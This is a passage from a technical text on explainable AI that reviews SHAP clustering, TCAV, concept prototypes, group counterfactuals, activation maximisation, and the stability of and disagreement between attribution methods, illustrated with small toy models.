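SHAP values can be clustered too, as Kage and Andreadis (2021) show in *Class Introspection*. They gave handwritten ones and eights the same label, trained a network, and tried to recover the two digits from its SHAP values. After they compressed the 784 values for each image to five numbers, a clustering algorithm found two groups in the merged class. The same procedure found none in the raw images. The network had evidently learned to recognise the two shapes separately.

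Ones and eights are an easy case because they look so different. Kage and Andreadis report that the result depends heavily on the distance at which the algorithm counts two points as neighbours, and that their compression step discards the spatial arrangement of the pixels. They consider the method in its present form unsuitable for complex photographs.

### Prototypes built from concepts

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, reduce the problem of objects appearing in different places in different images by assigning relevance to concepts instead of pixels. They treat each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept, such as "feather" or "water", and calculate how much it contributed to the class score. Each training image then has a list of numbers, one per concept, and two images of flamingos can have similar lists even if the birds are in different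 parts of the picture.

For each class, Dreyer and colleagues describe these lists as a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

p(ν) = Σ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here ν is the list for one image, λᵢ is the weight of group i, and μᵢ and Σᵢ are its average and covariance. Each average is a prototype, and the training image closest to it illustrates it. A user can compare a new prediction with the nearest prototype and see, for example, that a flamingo was classified with less "red" and more "water" than usual.

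For ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic concept was a grey watermark with Chinese characters. A group of images far from the prototype showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network had learned to use the cats as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, this group received its own.

The user has to choose the number of prototypes. With only one, the two-route model's prototype would be (2, 2.5), halfway between two real explanations and unlike either. Adding prototypes separates the routes but makes the prototypes less stable when the training data change, and the covariance estimates become unreliable for classes with few images. Someone also has to decide what each neuron's concept means.

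### Testing a chosen concept across a class

Kim and colleagues begin with the concept instead. In their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary is the concept activation vector v. For a class score h and an image x with activations f(x), the sensitivity to the concept is

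S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" would mean that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the model's zebra score for 90 per cent of zebra pictures. Random pictures also produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random sets, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

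Using TCAV, the researchers found that stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and the concept "female" for "apron". To check the method, they trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that sometimes named the wrong thing. Accuracy on pictures without captions was a rough measure of how much each network relied on the image, and the TCAV scores closely matched it. Fifty people judged the same networks from saliency maps, four pictures at a time, and identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

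TCAV measures a concept's influence across a whole class, but it can miss a concept when inputs qualify for the class by two equally common routes. If half the members of class C qualify through x₁ and half through x₂, raising x₁ slightly increases the class score for only half of them. The TCAV score for x₁ is then exactly 0.5, and the significance test would discard a concept that half the class depends on. The TCAV score also ignores the size of the effect, since it counts only whether S is positive. Because the user supplies the concepts, TCAV could have confirmed that a classifier relied on source tags only if someone had already thought to test for them.

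### Counterfactuals for whole groups

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, say the major shortcoming of counterfactual methods is that they explain only single cases. The simplest extension applies one change to everyone in a group. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) gives the example of adding 40 points to an applicant's credit score and 5,000 to her income. The more members of the group this change gets accepted, the better the explanation holds for the group.

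A shared change can include steps that individual members do not need. In the two-route model, an applicant at (0.5, 0) needs to raise x₁ by slightly more than 0.125, and one at (0, 0.4) needs to raise x₂ by slightly more than 0.1. The single change with the smallest total that brings both into class C includes both increases, so each applicant makes one that has no effect on their outcome. Dividing them into two groups removes the unnecessary increases and reveals the two routes.

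Methods differ in how they form the groups. AReS, introduced in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), learns a set of rules, each with a subgroup description, a condition and a recommended change. For example, a rule for applicants under 30 might recommend that those with savings below £1,000 raise them to £3,000. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) finds the groups and their changes in a single optimisation and reports that fairly few groups are enough.

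T-CREx, the method in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), describes regions of the input space where most points belong to the desired class. For the two-route model, the rules "x₁ above 0.625" and "x₂ above 0.5" would describe both routes completely. However, T-CREx learns its rules from decision trees that approximate the model, so a rule can be wrong wherever the trees differ from the model. Such rules are also of little use when the inputs are pixels.

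For images, Xie and colleagues train a generator on the whole dataset to separate each picture into one code for class-related features and another for everything else. They then gradually change the class code, keeping the other fixed, until the classifier's label changes. The space of class codes gives an overview of how the classes relate, but it also reflects whatever the generator has learned about the data.

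All these methods can miss a route that is rare in the inputs. Suppose 1 per cent of class C enters through x₂. The average absolute SHAP values are then (3.96, 0.05), which makes x₂ look negligible. A random sample of 100 class members has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of that route, in which case clustering the sample would find only the other route. The source tag was much easier to catch because it appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. A random sample of 20 of those pictures would have had about a 1 per cent chance of missing it.

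## Whether a generated image shows what the model has learned about a class

Activation maximisation concerns a class rather than a single decision. But a representation of a class has to cover every form its members take, and each search returns only one input. The two-route model, s = max(4x₁, 5x₂), shows how much that input can leave out. As before, an input belongs to class C when s is above 2.5.

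### An extreme member of the class

Activation maximisation does not show where a class begins or what its ordinary members look like, because it searches for the highest score and most members score well below that. In the two-route model, (0.7, 0.1) belongs to class C with a score of 2.8, but a search that started there would continue until x₁ reached 1.

With photographs, the search often exaggerates a class by repeating its features. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) explains that each step towards a higher "ostrich" score can both strengthen the ostriches already in the image and add fragments of new ones. If one ostrich head raises the score, several may raise it further, so the image can fill with heads that have no bodies.

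*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compares photographs of five dog breeds with generated images of the same breeds by plotting the activations in a network's last hidden layer in two dimensions. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images from the methods that adjust an image's component waves instead of its pixels all fell at about the same point, away from every cluster. Distances on such a plot are only approximate, but these images seem to lack much of what distinguishes the breeds.

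### One form of the class

At (0.9, 0.1), 4x₁ is 3.6 and 5x₂ is 0.5, so the gradient is (4, 0). Gradient ascent raises x₁ and stops at (1, 0.1), where the score is 4. From (0.1, 0.9), it raises x₂ and stops at (0.1, 1), where the score is 5. The starting point determines which route appears in the result. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* notes that the problem is generally non-convex and that gradient ascent searches only for a local maximum, a point that no small step can improve.

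A search that always found the highest score would do worse. Every input that scores 5 has x₂ = 1, so the search would never reveal that x₁ can also put an input in the class. The model 5x₂ has the same maximum score, but it gives (1, 0) a score of 0 and excludes it from the class.

Random starts solve the problem in the two-route model. If x₁ and x₂ each start anywhere between 0 and 1, 60 per cent of searches end with x₂ at 1 because of its route and 40 per cent end with x₁ at 1, so a set of ten searches would miss one of the routes less than 1 per cent of the time. Random starts help less in deep networks. Nguyen and colleagues cite Erhan and colleagues' finding that different random starts usually led to the same image.

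### Starting from clusters of real images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's remedy is to start each search from a different kind of real image. For the class "bell pepper", they recorded the 4,096 activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs produced in the network's last hidden layer. They compressed these to two numbers per photograph and grouped the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and ran activation maximisation starting from the resulting blurry image.

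In the two-route model, clusters centred on (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would lead to (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), which together show both routes. The ten bell pepper images included a single red pepper on white, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "movie theater" images showed rows of seats inside and the façade by day and by night, and the "bow tie" images included cats wearing bow ties.

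Nguyen and colleagues also started the search from blends of two photographs taken from different clusters. It usually produced one form or the other rather than a mixture. This suggests that the forms are separate peaks in the score, as they are in the two-route model.

The search does not always preserve the form of its starting image, however. It turned a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper into a whole one. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with bell peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search tends towards them. For some units inside the network, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. A form's absence from the generated images is therefore weak evidence that the network does not recognise it.

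The starting image can also add content to the result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that averaged photographs help by supplying an overall colour layout. If so, a blue sky in the result may come from the photographs rather than from anything required for the network to recognise the class. When they started from photographs of fish in the "fishing reel" class, the search added more fish instead of a reel. Fish may raise the network's score for reels, or the search may only have built on the fish already in the starting image.

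Users choose the number of clusters by hand, and Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number of forms as an open question. Ten clusters give ten starting points even if the network recognises only two forms, and a rare form may not get a cluster. Starting the search from photographs also loses part of the method's main advantage, because a cue that appears in none of them cannot influence where the search begins.

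### Evidence against the class

Maximising a score removes anything that lowers it. Suppose a third feature counts against class C:

s = max(4x₁, 5x₂) − 6x₃

The search reduces x₃ to zero, but a penalty on size does the same to a feature that the model ignores. The result therefore does not show whether x₃ is irrelevant or decisive. It is decisive here, because no input with x₃ = 1 scores above −1. Minimising the score instead gives (0, 0, 1), which reveals the effect of x₃. With photographs, minimising has the same weaknesses as maximising, and may show only one of the many features that lower a class's score.

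The model can also assign an image generated for one class to another class that scores higher. If class D's score is 4.5x₁ and the model chooses the class with the higher score, the search that ends at (1, 0.1) has found an input that scores 4 for C and 4.5 for D, so the model would assign this "image of C" to D.

Real networks also assign many generated images to the wrong class. Görgün and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 network images that earlier methods had generated to raise that network's class scores. It assigned the images from the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues to the intended class only 21 per cent of the time, and those from MACO 29 per cent. Görgün and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant features in the images. Two of the images that Nguyen and colleagues generated for "grocery store" were similarly misclassified, as "custard apple" and "fig". These errors are more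 understandable, because real photographs of grocery stores often show rows of fruit.

### Content supplied by the prior

Limiting the search to realistic inputs makes the result easier to recognise, but it can change what a viewer infers about the class. Suppose a generator has learned from data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Searching the two-route model with this generator gives (1, 1). The viewer could easily conclude that class C needs both features, although either is enough.

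Realism scores do not reveal this kind of error. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common one, compares the activations that generated and real images produce in a network, and lower values are better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that methods with a learned prior inevitably get lower FID scores, because the prior forces their images to resemble natural ones. This improvement comes from the generator, so it would appear even if the classifier had learned something strange about the class. The reference network that Schneider and Vlachos recommend is a better safeguard because it helps separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's.

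### Whether generated images and photographs activate the same units

If a generated image of a cat shows what a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they used the method of Olah and colleagues to generate ten images optimised for the class score of the Inception-V1 network. They then compared the activations these images produced in every layer with those produced by photographs that the network had classified correctly.

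Their measure was rank correlation, which is high when two images put a layer's units in a similar order from least to most active. They rescaled it as follows:

similarity = (r_generated − r_other) / (r_same − r_other)

Here r_generated is the average correlation between generated images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_other is the average between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means a generated image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

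The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch extended to layers supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

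A generated image still shows something the network responds to, because it raises the class score. The test undermines the assumption that photographs of the class raise the score in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, because an image could pass and still mislead.

Researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its generated images show almost anything, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

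### What the highest and lowest inputs cannot guarantee

Better search methods would not remove every difficulty. Geirhos and colleagues suppose that a search works perfectly and gives a user the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, along with both scores. They then ask whether the user can predict the score of any other input.

Two very simple models show why this can fail:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Score at (1, 0) |
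|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ + x₂ | 0 at (0, 0) | 5 at (1, 1) | 4 |
| x₁ + 4x₂ | 0 at (0, 0) | 5 at (1, 1) | 1 |

The user gets the same information about both models. If membership again requires a score above 2.5, (1, 0) belongs to the class in one model but not in the other. Any single prediction of its score must be wrong by at least 1.5 for one of the models. With more lopsided weights, such as 4.99 and 0.01, this minimum error rises to almost 2.5.

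A user who knew only the two scores could do about as well by guessing 2.5, halfway between them, which is never wrong by more than 2.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, for networks that fit their training data as well as possible, or for functions that never fall as an input rises. In these cases, a user cannot even be sure of telling from the images whether a new input's score is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

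The guarantee improves only when the user already knows a lot about the model. The two extremes are enough if the user knows the score is constant or a straight-line function of a single input. If the user knows the score changes slowly everywhere, the images can at least show which end of the range a new input is nearer.

Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this result concerns the worst case, so a person may still predict a particular unit's responses better than chance, as some have in experiments. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly find, but they do not establish how often training finds them.

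Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have the same weakness, because two models can perform identically on a test set and differ on some future input. This is true in the worst case, but a test set samples ordinary inputs, so its error rate is a reasonable estimate of the error rate on similar inputs. The highest-scoring input provides no comparable estimate because it is not a sample.

### Prototype Generation and closeness to the average

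Tagade and Rumbelow of Leap Laboratories wrote their 2023 preprint largely in response to the test of internal activations. They define a prototype as an input that maximises a class score while keeping the network's activations close to those from natural images. They start with a random image and adjust it until the network assigns every class about the same probability. They then raise the class score, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and moving the image randomly at each step.

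To choose the random movements, Tagade and Rumbelow compared 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting. They kept the combination that produced the goldfish prototype with activations most like the average for 100 goldfish photographs.

They tested the method on 11 other ImageNet classes. For each class, they averaged the activations from 100 photographs and measured how closely a prototype matched that average. The table gives the mean rank correlation across all layers.

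| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Individual photographs of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Rescaling the ResNet-18 averages with the formula above gives a similarity of about 1.4, compared with values near 0 for most layers in the earlier test. Olah and colleagues' method did much worse on the same network, with correlations of 0.33 for "mosquito net", 0.22 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.31 for "flute".

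Tagade and Rumbelow also measured L₁ distance, which depends on how strongly each unit responds as well as how the units rank. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the class average than individual photographs were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers. Their stricter criterion for rank correlation held in only 38 layers.

These results counter the objection that generated images must activate a network unnaturally. They are weaker evidence that a prototype represents its class. The settings were tuned on the same kind of similarity that the test measured, though on a different class. Photographs of other classes also reached 0.41, so much of the similarity probably reflects what photographs have in common.

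Closeness to an average is also a poor test of coverage. Suppose the two-route model has two inner units that compute 4x₁ and 5x₂, and that half the photographs of class C are (1, 0) and the other half are (0, 1). The two kinds of photograph produce activations of (4, 0) and (0, 5), which average (2, 2.5).

| Input | Activations | L₁ distance from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a photograph | (4, 0) | 4.5 | 4 |
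| (0, 1), a photograph | (0, 5) | 4.5 | 5 |
| (1, 0.1), from gradient ascent | (4, 0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2.5) | 0 | 2.5 |

The result of gradient ascent is closer to the average than either photograph, but only because x₂ kept a little of its starting value, and it still shows only one route. An image can therefore be closer to the average than every photograph and still show only half of what the model has learned. The input that matches the average exactly is not in the class, because its score is not above 2.5.

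Tagade and Rumbelow's tests on new photographs are more informative, because they check a specific prediction. In the test of the prediction about mortarboards and faces, ResNet-18's accuracy was 92.3 per cent on photographs without a face and 70.5 per cent on photographs with one. The average probability it assigned to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The mortarboard prototype alone did not indicate this effect, because the prediction depended on comparing it with the "academic gown" prototype.

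The gown prototype had a light-skinned face, so they also predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on people with darker skin. It was right for 60 per cent of the photographs of people with darker skin and 72.5 per cent of those of people with lighter skin. With about 50 photographs in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Both experiments fit Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use generated images to suggest things to test, not as confirmation.

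### Later methods that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from one photograph, x₀, and exaggerates whatever in it raises the score. In simplified form, it solves

maximise h(x) − λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

where h is the class score, f gives the activations in an early layer and λ controls how far they may move. With a moderate λ, the results passed Geirhos and colleagues' test. Their activations correlated with those from photographs of the class even more strongly than the photographs' activations did with one another.

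The method can make a mistake visible. In a photograph of archery that a network had labelled "chainsaw", it turned orange-tipped arrows into something like a saw's handle and their grey shafts into a blade. Each result is based on one photograph, so a varied set of photographs can also show several forms of a class. But the user has to collect that set, and each result still explains only one photograph.

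It can also draw things that the network did not detect in the photograph. When the search raised the "school bus" score for a picture of an iguana, parts of the iguana began to look like a bus, although the picture had originally lowered that score. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends masking the result with a saliency map scaled across many photographs, to hide areas that originally had little effect. The paper also warns that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

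Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, matches a new image to photographs of a class instead of maximising the score. It records how strongly each pattern appears in several of the network's layers, sorts the values for each pattern and averages the sorted values across the photographs. It then adjusts the new image until its own sorted values match those averages. Sorting discards position, so the values 0, 3, 0 and 1 match 3, 1, 0 and 0. An image crowded with ostrich heads would contain too many high values to match.

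VITAL addresses the problem of extreme images. In the plot of dog breeds, its images fell near the centres of the right clusters, and ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 67 per cent of VITAL's images, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs and 13 per cent of MACO's images.

The success comes partly from using the photographs as the target. If every photograph of a bird contains grass and the grass affects the activations in the network's inner layers, VITAL may draw grass even if the class score doesn't depend on it. Görgün and colleagues can reduce this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, but their standard procedure for whole classes matches the unweighted activations.

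Averaging over photographs that show different forms may also blend the forms or favour the most common one. The user can take the photographs from one cluster at a time, but this again requires choosing how many clusters to use. Neither classification accuracy nor CLIP's recognition rate would reveal a missing form, since ten nearly identical pictures of a red bell pepper could score as well on both as ten pictures of different kinds of bell pepper.

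## Whether explanations are stable and agree with one another

A user has reason to be suspicious if a heatmap moves to another part of a photograph after an invisible change, or if two methods give different reasons for the same refusal. Neither proves a mistake, because the model may really behave differently on the changed photograph, and the two methods may be measuring different things.

### Measuring stability

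The simplest of the formulas that Subhash and colleagues collect is max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation E within a distance r of the input x:

max-sensitivity = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

In the small model, s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the gradient is (2 + 3x₂, 3x₁, 0). Moving the input by a distance r therefore changes the gradient by at most 3r. With r = 0.1, the change is at most 0.3, which is small compared with the gradient's length of 5.8 at (1, 1, 1).

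Another formula, local stability, divides each change in the explanation by the distance between the two inputs before taking the maximum, so it penalises a sudden jump more than a gradual drift of the same size. A third formula averages over the neighbourhood, which keeps a few isolated points from determining the result. Subhash and colleagues warn that a strict limit on local stability also suppresses changes in the explanation where the prediction changes. They add that this kind of stability does not apply to global explanations, because those are not tied to a particular input.

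The two-route model, s = max(4x₁, 5x₂), switches from one term to the other where 4x₁ equals 5x₂. The two inputs below lie on either side of the switch. Both are in class C, and their scores differ by only 0.04.

| Method | At (0.76, 0.6), score 3.04 | At (0.74, 0.6), score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | (3.04, 0) | (0, 3) |
| SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 | (2.1, 2.4) | (1.9, 2.6) |
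| SHAP from zeros | (1.54, 1.5) | (1.48, 1.52) |
| Nearest counterfactual | (0.625, 0.5) | (0.625, 0.5) |

The gradient is unstable here because only x₁ affects the model's score at the first input and only x₂ affects it at the second. A gradient that stayed the same would be wrong at one of them. The same switch is harder to defend for integrated gradients, which is supposed to divide the whole difference between the input's score and the baseline's. That difference hardly changes between the two inputs, and neither does the way SHAP divides it. SmoothGrad is stable because it averages gradients from both sides of the switch, but its result, (2.1, 2.4), is not the model's gradient at any input.

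### Invisible changes to a photograph

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured this kind of instability on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness levels, the 1,000 pixels ranked most important before and after the change overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. Two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a photograph of about 50,000 would overlap by about 2 per cent.

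Overlap is a strict measure, because a pixel can leave the top 1,000 after a tiny change in its importance score. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Changes they designed to alter the map while preserving the label disrupted it much more. In one case, the highlighted region for a correctly classified trailer truck moved to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

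They trace the problem to the curvature of the score and the number of inputs. A small change δ to the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. H is zero for a linear model, so its gradient never changes. For a score of the form g(w·x), the relative change in each gradient entry is

(w·δ) × g″ / g′

If every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of w, then w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 with n equal entries, that sum is √n, which is about 387 for a photograph with 150,000 input values and 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072. This fits their finding that the maps of CIFAR-10 pictures were more robust.

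Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two maps comes from the network, not the saliency methods, because each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own input. This is a good defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it does not help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. She needs a result that holds for any photograph she might have taken of the same tissue, which a single gradient can't provide. Averaging over nearby inputs suits this purpose better, and Subhash and colleagues cite evidence that it can make explanations more faithful as well as more stable.

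### A shift that leaves the outputs unchanged

The defence fails if the explanation changes while the model's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with two networks for handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every value, and its first layer had adjusted constants that cancelled the shift:

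b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Here m is the shift, w is the vector of a unit's weights, and b₁ and b₂ are the unit's constants in the two networks. The networks had identical outputs and gradients for every picture.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each produced the same maps for both networks, but gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation did not. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was a vector of zeros but identical maps when it was a black image, because black was 0 for the first network and −1 for the second. When Kindermans and colleagues then used a chequered pattern as the shift, integrated gradients gave different maps even with the black baseline, and the pattern appeared in the maps.

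The small model reproduces most of this. If we subtract 1 from each feature and adjust the formula to match, the input (1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0) and still scores 5.

| Method | Original features | Shifted features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, 3, 0) | (5, 3, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (5, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | (3.5, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted too | (3.5, 1.5, 0) | (3.5, 1.5, 0) |

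The last row suggests an objection to the criticism of integrated gradients. The baseline represents the absence of a feature, so when the meaning of the input values changes, the baseline should change too. The formula depends on the gradients along the path and the difference between input and baseline, and both stay the same when the input and baseline shift by the same amount. This also holds for the chequered shift if the analyst adds the pattern to the baseline.

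Gradient times input can't be corrected in this way because it has no baseline to move. Its result depends on which value the developers happened to code as zero, which is a fault in the method. With integrated gradients, the problem is unclear reporting. "A baseline of zeros" means black in one network and the average colour in another, so anyone publishing a map should say what the baseline looks like.

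### Random seeds

LIME and many versions of SHAP use random sampling, so running them again with a different seed can give different feature scores for the same input. Since the model hasn't changed, the difference is entirely sampling error.

In the small model, x₁ adds 2 points if it joins before x₂ and 5 if it joins after. A program that sampled one ordering would return (2, 3, 0) or (5, 0, 0) with equal probability, so half of seeds would rank x₂ first. With ten orderings, about 1 per cent of seeds would. The standard deviation of the estimate for x₁ is 1.5/√n for n orderings, which is 0.15 for 100 orderings.

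LIME's slopes vary too, because when it fits a straight line to a curved score, the result depends on which altered copies of the input it draws. Suppose the copies vary each feature around (1, 1, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.3 and may exceed 1. With 100 copies, the slope for x₁ averages 5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.16 across random seeds. Using 400 copies would halve the slope's standard deviation.

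When there are few features, an exact calculation removes the sampling error. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of seven features. For a dataset with twenty features, which have more than a million subsets, they used 3,000 samples after checking that more would make little difference. A simpler check is to repeat the explanation with several random seeds and report the spread. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an apparent fault in a model's reasoning may only be noise unless it reappears across runs.

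*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on data about malnutrition in Madagascar. It adds random noise to each input ten times and scores the stability of the explanation, with 1 meaning no change.

| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost, a boosted set of trees | 0.978 | 0.658 |
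| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 |

Ralinirina and colleagues suggest that SHAP did better on the tree models because TreeSHAP does not use sampling, whereas the KernelSHAP method they used for the network does. The evidence is limited, since the dataset has 253 records and the audit covered 30 test cases. The highest score is also partly misleading, because TreeSHAP gave every feature a value of zero in some cases where XGBoost was nearly certain. An explanation that is always zero is perfectly stable, so a stability score needs to be paired with a faithfulness test.

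### Several counterfactuals for one input

At (0.5, 0.375) the two-route model scores 2, and raising either feature by 0.125 brings the input to the edge of class C, so the two counterfactuals are equally near. If x₂ were 0.37, the nearest counterfactual would change x₁, and if x₂ were 0.38, it would change x₂. Showing only the nearest counterfactual therefore makes the explanation unstable. An applicant could get completely different advice after a trivial correction to her record, although either change would work before and after the correction.

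Mothilal and colleagues generated up to eight counterfactuals per input with each of two methods. The first was Wachter and colleagues' search, run repeatedly from random starting points, which sometimes found the same counterfactual again. The second was DiCE, which rewards differences within the set. They then counted how often each method changed each feature. On a credit dataset with 20 features, the two methods' counts agreed less with each other than the counts from Wachter and colleagues' method agreed with LIME or SHAP. Even when each counterfactual is valid, then, which features change depends heavily on the search method.

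Retraining can also invalidate a counterfactual, because the nearest one lies on the boundary by design and has no margin for error. In the small model, (0.5, 1, 1) scores exactly 2.5 and so leaves class C. If new data raise the coefficient 3 to 3.1, the same point scores 2.55 and is back in the class. A counterfactual with x₁ at 0.45 would still be valid, with a score of about 2.3, but it requires a larger change. The SHAP values for (1, 1, 1) change only slightly with the retraining, from (3.5, 1.5, 0) to (3.55, 1.55, 0).

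Attributions can be the less stable of the two when features are correlated. If x₃ always equals x₂ in the data, training could just as easily produce 2x₁ + 3x₁x₃. The predictions on realistic inputs would be the same, but the SHAP values relative to a baseline of zeros would change to (3.5, 0, 1.5). Each attribution is faithful to its own model. The theorem about correlated features in *The Attribution Impossibility* applies to cases like this.

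### Different starting points for activation maximisation

Activation maximisation has no original input to perturb, so the equivalent test is to repeat the search from different starting points. In the small model, two runs differ only in x₃, by a third on average, because x₃ keeps its random starting value. In the two-route model, the result depends on the starting point because the class has two forms.

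Swapping values between two results helps show whether the difference between them is noise or informative. In the small model, swapping the x₃ values of (1, 1, 0.7) and (1, 1, 0.1) does not change the score, so that difference is leftover noise. In the two-route model, replacing the first value of (1, 0.1) with the first value of (0.1, 1) gives (0.1, 0.1), and the score falls from 4 to 0.5. That difference is informative, and a method that removed it to make explanations more stable would hide one of the routes.

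Activation maximisation in a deep network often produces the same image from different random starts, even if the class has several forms, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 often found the results disagreed. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one said the values could not be compared between methods.

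Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. At (1, 0, 1) in the small model, the gradient is (2, 3, 0) and gradient times input is (2, 0, 0). The gradient ranks the second feature highest and gradient times input ranks the first highest, so both measures are zero with k = 1.

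"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on tabular data, news articles and photographs. One of the tabular datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement on the top features was higher, but it was measured on the top five of the seven features. Two random selections of five would share 71% of their features on average, and always at least 60%.

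Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. For integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues had chosen sample sizes large enough for the explanations to settle, so random seeds are unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

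In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and in about another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is especially risky, because a correct explanation of a faulty model should look strange.

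Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure of 86 per cent evidently combines the first two groups, so it describes 12 people. The two who proposed measuring faithfulness would still have had to choose among conflicting metrics.

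### Different measurements and different baselines

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS but blame it mainly on differences in what the methods measure. They trained a network on artificial data with the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ averages 2. For a case with X₂ = 2, a perfectly trained network would have a gradient of 1 for that feature. Gradient times input would give 2, the amount X₂ adds compared with zero. Integrated gradients with the average case as its baseline would give 0, because this X₂ is exactly average. All three numbers are correct.

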